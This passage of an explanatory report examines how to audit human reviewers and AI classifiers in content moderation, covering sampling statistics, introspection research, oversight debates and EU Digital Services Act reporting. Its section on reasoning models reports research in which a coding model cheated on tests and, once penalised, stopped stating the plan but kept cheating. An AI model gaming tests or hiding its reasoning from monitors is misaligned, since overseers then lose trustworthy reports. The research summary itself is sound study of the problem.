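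The individual mistakes are perhaps more informative. All six models classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, a mistake no careful Japanese speaker would make. A human reviewer failed to label a clip about a fictional serial killer as violent, but all six models labeled it correctly. People and models make somewhat different mistakes, so a company can use each to check the other.

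Auditing only flagged posts doesn't show how many harmful posts a moderation system misses. Majumdar and colleagues checked the decisions of Bluesky's system, in which software applies the labels for sexual and graphic content and human moderators apply those for rudeness, intolerance and threats. They judged 84% of a sample of moderated posts harmful, but in a random sample of all posts, the system had caught only 12% of the harmful ones.

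Random sampling is an inefficient way to find misses, since only 27 of the 1,000 random posts were harmful. Majumdar and colleagues therefore also reviewed the 1,000 unmoderated posts most similar in meaning to the moderated ones, and judged 346 of them harmful. A company could search for missed threats the same way, by reviewing the dismissed and unflagged chats most similar to confirmed threats. This would find examples to learn from, but it wouldn't provide an overall miss rate, because the sample is deliberately unrepresentative.

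### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a reviewer decides 100 test cases correctly. Her error rate may still not be zero, because someone who makes a mistake in every 50 cases would get through 100 without one about 13% of the time. To show that an error rate is below p, a company needs a run of correct decisions that would be unlikely if the rate were as high as p. At 95% confidence, the number of cases n must satisfy

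(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For small p, this gives n ≈ 3 / p. Conversely, if n cases produce no errors, the error rate is probably no higher than 3 / n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who claimed to have had no complications. The rule works for n above about 30, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes it as very accurate for large n. A company therefore needs about 300 cases without an error to show that the error rate is below 1%.

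A fixed classifier has to pass this test once per version. A change to the prompt, the policy text or the flagging threshold counts as a new version, because it can change the decisions. A department of 50 reviewers needs 300 cases for each person, or 15,000 in all, and has to repeat the test as reviewers' judgment drifts and as new reviewers replace those who leave.

Even these numbers are optimistic, because a good reviewer will often fail.

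| True error rate | Chance of deciding 300 cases without an error |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 5% |

A reviewer who is wrong once in 200 cases meets the 1% standard but would fail this test more than three times out of four. The company could allow her one error, but it would then need about 475 cases for the same confidence.

Misses and false alarms need separate tests. Showing that a reviewer misses fewer than 1% of dangerous users takes 300 dangerous cases, and showing that she refers fewer than 1% of harmless users takes 300 harmless ones. If the company seeds ten dangerous cases a week into her queue, the first test takes 30 weeks. Her standards may change in that time, in which case the result would average her old and new standards.

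Testing the team as a whole takes far fewer cases. If the company spreads 300 cases evenly over the 50 reviewers, each gets six, and a perfect result shows that the team's average error rate is probably below 1%. This may be good enough for comparing a department with a classifier, but it gives little information about any one reviewer. Suppose that 49 reviewers make no mistakes and one makes the wrong decision about 30% of the users whose files she opens. The team's error rate is 0.6%, which meets the standard, and she has a 12% chance of getting all six of her test cases right.

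A company may not need such strict proof. Reviewers of difficult chats probably make errors far more often than 1% of the time, and it may be more useful to know whether a particular reviewer misses 10% of threats or 30%. About 100 dangerous cases per reviewer would usually be enough to tell, since the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points at 10% and 9 at 30%. Testing 50 reviewers would still take 5,000 seeded cases, but a large company could realistically do this over a year.

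### Detecting change

Walter Shewhart devised the control chart in the 1920s to monitor factory production, and it works for reviewers too. The company plots the share of cases a reviewer refers each week and draws limits on either side of her usual share p:

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here n is the number of cases she decides in a week. If nothing has changed, the weekly figure will almost always stay within the limits, so a figure outside them is a reason to investigate.

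A reviewer who normally refers 5% of accounts and decides 200 a week has chart limits of about 0.4% and 9.6%. If her rate rises to 7%, the chart will detect the change in only about 7% of weeks. A team of 50 such reviewers decides 10,000 accounts a week and has limits of 4.3% and 5.7%, so the team's chart would show the same change almost at once if every reviewer's rate rose that much. If half became stricter and half more lenient, the team's chart could show no change.

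The company can't tell from a point outside the limits what has changed. Reviewers may have become stricter, or a new classifier may be sending them worse cases. To find out which, the company can seed cases of similar difficulty every month and chart the results on those alone. A classifier is easier to check because the company can rerun last month's test set. If the answers differ, the classifier or its settings have changed.

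### Confirming a repair

When a company corrects a classifier, it can rerun the failed cases and all the old ones to check that the fix hasn't broken something else. It also needs fresh cases, because a developer who keeps adjusting a classifier until it passes a test set has shown only that it passes that set, and can no longer apply the rule of three to the results.

Confirming that training has improved a reviewer is harder, because reviewers often stop making an error without any training. In the fingerprint experiment, examiners were retested on a total of four pairs that they had wrongly declared a match, and they repeated none of those errors. They repeated 30% of their false exclusions, where they had wrongly declared that two prints from the same finger did not match. Nobody had told them about their mistakes or retrained them. A training course between the two tests would have appeared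 to correct every false match and 70% of the false exclusions.

A company that retrains the reviewers with the worst scores will see the same false improvement, because some of them were merely unlucky. To find out whether the training works, it should train a randomly chosen half of the reviewers and test both halves on new cases. With a small team, though, the test would detect only a large difference.

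### Where classifier tests mislead

A classifier can pass a large test and still perform badly in use, often because the test cases differ from real traffic. The best model in the research by Majumdar and colleagues reached an F1 score of 0.92 on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, but only 0.60 on random posts. Precision fell partly because harmful posts are rarer among random posts, which makes false alarms a larger share of all flags. But recall also fell, from 97% to 67%, which rarity alone can't explain. Bluesky's system had already detected the moderated posts, so they were probably easier to classify than the harmful posts it had missed. A company that builds its test set from its own past enforcement would overstate its classifier's performance in the same way.

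Models trained for one job may also fail at a similar one. Llama Guard, a safety model built to check prompts and answers in AI systems, scored 0.14 on the random Bluesky posts, while the general-purpose model it was built from scored 0.44. Giving Llama Guard the full policy did not close the gap.

People who want to avoid detection choose their wording deliberately, so their messages aren't the random sample that the rule of three assumes. Suppose a classifier misses 0.5% of harmful messages, which is below the 1% standard. If each rewording of a threat has an independent 0.5% chance of getting through, someone who tries 500 has a 92% chance of getting at least one through. That person needs some sign of which attempts succeeded, and a company that suspends accounts after a few flags would stop them much earlier. Auditors can search for such rewordings, but finding none is weaker evidence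 than a clean result on random traffic, because the next attacker may be more inventive than the auditors.

A supplier may also update a rented model but keep its name, and the company's last test result then describes a model that is no longer running. Suppliers withdraw models too. Google retired Gemini 1.5 Pro while Wang and colleagues were still working on their election posts, so they used a newer version. Unless the company runs its own copy, it may be unable to replay last year's decisions.

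Language models can give different answers to the same text. Developers can reduce this variation by setting the "temperature", which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero, as both Wang and Majumdar and their colleagues did. A safeguard that runs with other settings needs several runs per test case. If a model flags a threat in nine runs out of ten, a single run will usually not reveal that it sometimes misses the threat. Models also sometimes give no answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash returned nothing for about 4% of the roughly 98,000 election posts when asked whether they contained hate speech. An auditor should ask what happens to such cases in the real system, since a program that treats a missing answer as "safe" would let all of them through.

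People also supply the right answers in a test set. Wang and colleagues found that annotators further to the political right were somewhat more likely to label a post hate speech and slightly less likely to label it speculation. A classifier's measured error rate therefore depends partly on whose labels the company chose. Wrong labels limit how much a test can prove. If 2% of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier has only about a 0.2% chance of matching 300 of them in a row, and a classifier that matched all 300 would probably have learned the labellers' mistakes.

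Even a classifier that gives the same answer every time can be hard to understand. An auditor might discover that it flags the man with the parking question unless he calls his book a thriller, without knowing why that word matters. She can test "thriller" on a thousand other chats to see how general the effect is. But she has to think of testing the word first, and she can't learn from the classifier which words to try next.

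## Stated reasons, responsibility and access for outsiders

An auditor who discovers that a classifier reacts to the word "thriller" can't ask it why, but she can ask a reviewer why she dismissed the case of the man with the parking question. The reviewer might answer that the man had described the plot of his story in detail before he mentioned a car park. The auditor can check this against the chat, ask why the plot outweighed the grudge, and recommend more training if the answers are bad. Many people would keep a person in the escalation path for this reason even if software made fewer mistakes. The argument works only if the reviewer's stated reasons are her actual reasons and she had enough control over the result to deserve the blame for it.

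### Reasons people give

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson cast doubt on the first assumption in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the experimenters asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When the experimenters suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

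In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words, some chosen to prompt a particular answer later. A student who had learned "ocean" and "moon" might be more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Such pairs raised the share of target answers from 10% to 20%. The students mostly gave other reasons for their answers, such as that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

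Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often cannot observe what influenced them and instead report what would plausibly have influenced anyone. In several experiments, outsiders who had only read about the situation guessed much the same influences as the participants reported. A reviewer's account of her decision could likewise describe how a sensible reviewer would decide rather than what actually influenced her.

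Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the test was unfair. The effect of position shows up only across many shoppers, so no single shopper could have noticed it. That is a reasonable defence of the shoppers, but it doesn't help an auditor much. The influence of the previous case, or of a long run of harmless chats, also shows up only across many decisions, so a reviewer would have the same difficulty reporting it.

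People can even give reasons for a decision they did not make. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues demonstrated this in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected. Participants noticed at the time in only 13% of these trials. Including those who later said they had suspected something, the figure was no more than 26%.

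Most of the others explained why they preferred the face in front of them, and some mentioned a feature, such as earrings, that the face they had chosen lacked. These explanations were about as detailed and confident as those for real choices. The phenomenon became known as choice blindness.

Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg found something similar with moral opinions, which are less trivial than a preference between two strangers' faces. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), they gave 160 people a questionnaire and secretly reversed the meaning of two of the statements each person had rated. When participants discussed their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and many argued for the opposite of what they had originally marked. A reviewer would presumably still remember whether she had called the police.

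An auditor can still use a written reason if she treats it as a claim to test. She can check whether the man described his plot first, and whether the reviewer dismisses other users who describe a plot. If the reviewer refers half of them, the plot can't be the whole reason. Choice blindness suggests that the company should record the reason at the same time as the decision, because a reviewer who has to explain an old case may defend whatever decision is on file, even if she didn't make it.

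### Reasons language models give

A reasoning model also writes out its reasons, and researchers test them much as Nisbett and Wilson tested the shoppers, by introducing an influence and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%.

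*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, offers a more favourable interpretation. A model can use a simple hint without mentioning it, but when METR's researchers made the hints complicated enough that the model had to work through them, its written reasoning nearly always showed that it had used them. By analogy, a model's written reasoning may be a fairly good record of how it pieced together several evenings of chat but a poor record of why it reacted to a single slur.

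Companies can also make written reasoning less informative by penalising what it reveals. Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that a model learning to write code often stated its plans to cheat on the tests. When the researchers penalised it for these statements, it eventually made far fewer of them but still cheated. If a company marks reviewers down for giving awkward reasons, they may well state those reasons less often but still act on them.

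Newer models have since replaced the ones in these experiments, so the percentages may be out of date. But the method still works, and an auditor can use it on a real case. If a model gives the missing plot as the reason for its decision, she can add a plot and see whether the decision changes.

### Is there a double standard?

In 2013, Eric Loomis received a six-year prison sentence in the United States, based partly on an algorithm's estimate that he was likely to reoffend. He appealed because the algorithm was a trade secret and he could not find out how it had estimated his risk, although he could not have directly examined the judge's thinking either.

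Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. They propose that an algorithm should have to justify itself as people do to each other, by referring to something like beliefs and goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining behaviour the "intentional stance". For the man with the parking question, such an explanation might be that the system took his request as a threat because he had complained about the same person for several evenings, with no description of the system's internal architecture.

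Two other philosophers, Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, defend a stricter standard for algorithms in certain situations, such as when a technical detail makes a system malfunction. An accurate explanation in terms of beliefs and goals can then still leave the fault hidden. For example, Mistral's moderation service gave friendly sentences about white nationalists nearly the highest possible score for hate. Saying that it "considered" the sentences hateful would not help an engineer repair it. Günther and Kasirzadeh also mention, without developing the point, that people have a right to privacy which machines lack. A company can open its software to kinds of inspection that would be intolerable for an employee.

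Both sides are right, one about banned users and the other about auditors. A user who wants to contest a ban needs a reason he can answer, and the standard that Zerilli and colleagues propose is high enough for that. An auditor looking for a fault needs more, especially because a fault in a classifier affects every user at once. Neither argument justifies preferring a human reviewer on the grounds that we can see how she decides.

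People tend to feel that they can see how another person reaches a decision. In three experiments with about 400 participants each, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (*The Human Black-Box*, 2022) asked online workers to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood the way a person or an algorithm makes a certain decision. Half of the workers first had to explain the process in detail.

| Decision | Person, no explanation first | Algorithm, no explanation first | Person, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
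|---|---|---|---|---|
| A defendant's risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| An applicant's video interview | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| A diagnosis from an MRI scan | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

Participants felt that they understood the judge much better than the algorithm, but having to explain what the judge does shrank the gap from 1.39 points to 0.19. The gap shrank less for recruiters, perhaps because people do know a little more about how recruiters work, or because the illusion of understanding can survive one attempt at an explanation.

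Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that people imagine how they would decide themselves and assume that another person does the same. In a further experiment, they told some participants that ordinary people are good at predicting reoffending and told others that ordinary people are bad at it. After trying to explain the judge's decisions, participants who had been told that people are good at it became 1.38 points less confident that they understood him, compared with a drop of only 0.48 in the other group. The message made no significant difference for the algorithm. In another experiment, writing about how they differed from a radiologist also reduced participants' illusion of understanding the radiologist.

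These experiments suggest that a regulator may ask fewer questions about reviewers than about classifiers because she can easily imagine being a reviewer. They measured how confident outsiders felt, so they don't show that judges and radiologists can't explain themselves.

### Who takes the blame

The second assumption was that a reviewer has enough control to be responsible for the outcome. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described what happens when a person in that position lacks control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who had little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation and its makers. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Much of the early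 blame fell on the operators, although a light on their control panel had misled them about whether a valve was closed.

A user who approves an AI agent's commands is clearly at risk of becoming a moral crumple zone, someone blamed for the failures of a system they had little control over. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. If the commands had been real, the log would have recorded each approval as a person's consent, no matter how little attention that person had paid.

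Trained reviewers have more control, but they still work with cases that a classifier selected and criteria that someone else wrote. Facebook told ProPublica that many of the disputed decisions were reviewers' mistakes, and it attributed none to a mistake in its guideline. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, by contrast, the plaintiffs blame OpenAI's leaders and say that the reviewers were right. Reviewers therefore don't always take the blame, at least when their colleagues tell a newspaper what happened.

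Blame can also be deserved. A reviewer who reads an explicit threat and closes the file because her shift is ending has done something wrong, and excusing her would remove one of the reasons for employing a person. Blame is fair only if she had the relevant information, enough time and the authority to act. It should also take account of both missed attacks and mistaken police visits. Because missed attacks make the news and mistaken visits usually don't, a reviewer who fears blame has a reason to refer too many people.

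Ben Green went further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect because they are poor at recognising when an algorithm is wrong. He also argued that the policies therefore give false reassurance, which helps governments to adopt faulty algorithms and lets agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for them. Green wants an agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable and that the proposed form of oversight works, and then to submit its case to public review.

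Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price give a partial reply in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). A person in an automated system may be there to correct errors, but also to justify decisions, to treat the people affected with dignity, or to slow the process down. They accept that lawmakers often add a person without deciding which job she has, and they want the law to specify the job and give her the means to do it. This seems right, but it limits what a company can claim. If the reviewer's job is to treat banned users with dignity, her presence is not evidence that the company misses fewer dangerous users.

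Johann Laux replies differently in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He accepts that human overseers may be incompetent or have bad motives. He would keep them but proposes rules for overseeing them too, including collective decisions, limited terms and a duty to give reasons.

Green wrote about government agencies, where an official usually receives an algorithm's recommendation and may overrule it. A reviewer who opens a flagged chat is in a similar position, so his first criticism probably applies to her at least in part. His demand for evidence applies fully, and Microsoft, for example, has not yet published a comparison of its abuse detection with and without human review.

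### What European law requires

The European Union requires platforms to tell outsiders a lot about their moderation. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers social networks, marketplaces and other online services. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra duties. Four of the act's articles concern reviewers most directly.

| Article | Main duty | What outsiders learn about reviewers' errors |
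|---|---|---|
| 15 | Publish a yearly report on moderation, including the accuracy and possible error rate of automated means | Nothing that the article requires |
| 20 | Give users a free internal complaints system | How many decisions the platform reversed, by people and software together |
| 37 | Very large platforms pay for a yearly independent audit | Whatever the auditor chooses to test and report |
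| 42 | Very large platforms report twice a year, with details of moderators' numbers, qualifications and languages | No error rate |

Companies therefore have to report error rates only for automated decisions. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out the templates they have had to use since July 2025. These have rows for the accuracy, precision and recall of automated means, but not of human reviewers. They also have no row for referrals to the police. Companies may choose to include "additional information on the accuracy of human reviewers" in a free-text field.

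This omission is stranger given Article 20, which forbids platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means and requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions. The law, like the policies Green criticised, relies on human judgment to correct the software, but it does not require anyone to measure how well that judgment works.

Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* traces the gap to how the EU chose its measures. In a 2020 questionnaire, the Commission asked companies what they already published voluntarily, and the final list of measures closely resembles the one in the questionnaire. Experts commissioned by Facebook had gone further in 2019, asking the company to publish precision and recall for both human and automated decisions. Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such figures, although, according to Davy, it already used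 them internally.

An audit under Article 37 could fill the gap, since the auditor has a right to see internal data. Zornetta (2026) considers these audits one of the Act's most significant innovations, because outsiders could not previously verify what platforms disclosed about themselves. But the Act doesn't require auditors to estimate reviewers' errors, and Davy found that the first audit reports barely address how to measure whether moderation works.

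Even the compulsory figures are hard to use. Companies had to publish the first reports in the new format by the end of February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the reports of eight large platforms. The figures that four of them gave for their own software are below.

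| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.0000 | 0.9600 | 0.5200 |
| TikTok | 0.9180 | 0.9760 | 0.9380 |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 |
| YouTube (excluding advertisements) | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 |

YouTube's software was correct about 99% of the time but found fewer than two in every 1,000 violations. If all three figures come from the same set of posts, about 1.1% of the posts broke the rules, and software that flagged nothing would have been just as accurate. YouTube may have calculated recall in an unusual way. But a reader who saw only the first column would think YouTube's software was better than TikTok's.

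Outsiders also can't reliably tell which decisions people made. Under Article 17, a platform must give an affected user a "clear and specific" explanation, as *Automated Transparency* (2024) puts it, and send an anonymised copy to a public database. Trujillo and colleagues found that X marked nearly all its database entries as involving no automation, which they consider implausible because X had acted on the posts almost at once. Facebook described extensive automation in its own report but marked none of its database entries as fully automated. Any comparison of human and automated decisions based on these data would therefore reflect how the platforms label their decisions.

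OpenAI also files under the Act. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its search function, the catalogue of custom chatbots, the developer forum and the first version of the video generator Sora. The letter cites Articles 15 and 24, which apply to ordinary platforms, but not the stricter Article 42. Its only statement on human review is that "human oversight and safeguards" supplement the automated systems. It contains no error figures and leaves the numbers to the Commission's templates, which require error figures only for software.

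Two of its notes show how much the counts depend on definitions. OpenAI counts each action separately, so removing one item and closing the account behind it are two actions. It also counts some warnings to users as suspensions of the service, so a rise in suspensions could mean that it sent more warnings. OpenAI's public page, *Trust & transparency*, also gives volumes, such as 126,597 reports to the US child-protection centre and 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026. Those figures reflect how busy the staff were, but an outsider would need the underlying cases to learn how often their decisions were right.

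### What contested decisions reveal

Outsiders learn about moderation errors mainly from appeals. In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users in the EU contested 165 million decisions through online platforms' internal complaints systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The Act also created independent bodies to settle disputes outside court, which overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025.

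It would be a mistake to conclude that platforms are wrong 30% of the time. Let R be the share of appeals that succeed, and k how many times more likely a wrongly punished user is to appeal than a rightly punished one. If the platform decides every appeal correctly, the share of all its decisions that were wrong is

e = R / (R + k(1 − R))

With R at 30%, almost any error rate is possible.

| How much likelier wrongly punished users are to appeal (k, invented) | Share of all decisions that were wrong |
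|---|---|
| Half as likely | 46% |
| Equally likely | 30% |
| 5 times | 8% |
| 20 times | 2% |

Nobody outside the platforms knows k, and it surely differs between groups. An influencer who earns her living from her account will appeal every decision, while someone who reads the notice in a second language may give up. The platform can also decide the appeal wrongly, or reverse a decision that was right on the evidence available at the time. Experts commissioned by Facebook wrote that reversal rates "should not stand in as the sole public metric of accuracy".

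The 30% figure also combines human and automated decisions, because the Commission's template doesn't ask platforms to separate complaints by whether a person or software made the original decision. On TikTok, where software alone handled 91% of the database entries that Trujillo and colleagues examined, most reversals presumably overturn software decisions, but on another platform most could overturn human ones. The figure therefore doesn't show whether reviewers or classifiers make more mistakes.

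Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* gives more detail about one independent body. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the centre received more than 24,000 disputes about six social media platforms, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It made some 10,285 decisions, with the following results:

| Result | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned after review of the content | 1,714 | 17% |
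| Upheld after review of the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Decided for the user by default, without the content | 7,378 | 72% |

The centre overturned 59% of the decisions it could review. Counting defaults as wins for users would raise the figure to 88%, but a default shows only that the platform failed to supply the material. The platforms cooperated even less often than the table suggests, because the centre can review some cases without their help. When a user complains that a harmful post is still online, the centre may view it through the user's own link.

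The 59% also depends on who complains. Three campaign groups against hate speech and ethnic hatred brought more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,900 disputes in which the centre saw the content. The centre sided with them 68% of the time, and with one of them, the Slovak group digiQ, 84% of the time. These groups look for posts that break the rules and report the clearest ones they find, so their success shows that platforms leave up a lot of hate speech, especially in smaller languages, but it can't show what share of all decisions about hate speech is wrong.

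Account suspensions are the closest match to AI companies' bans, and outsiders know least about them. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but got the relevant content in fewer than 150. Some platforms said they couldn't find it, although the user had supplied all the agreed details, and others sent only the user's profile description. A dispute body can do little about this because its decisions aren't binding, whereas a court could order the release of the Tumbler Ridge chat logs after OpenAI had refused to hand them over. The centre overturned 35% of the suspensions it could review, well below its average for other disputes. This could mean that platforms suspend accounts more carefully than they remove posts, or that they sent the centre the cases they expected to win.
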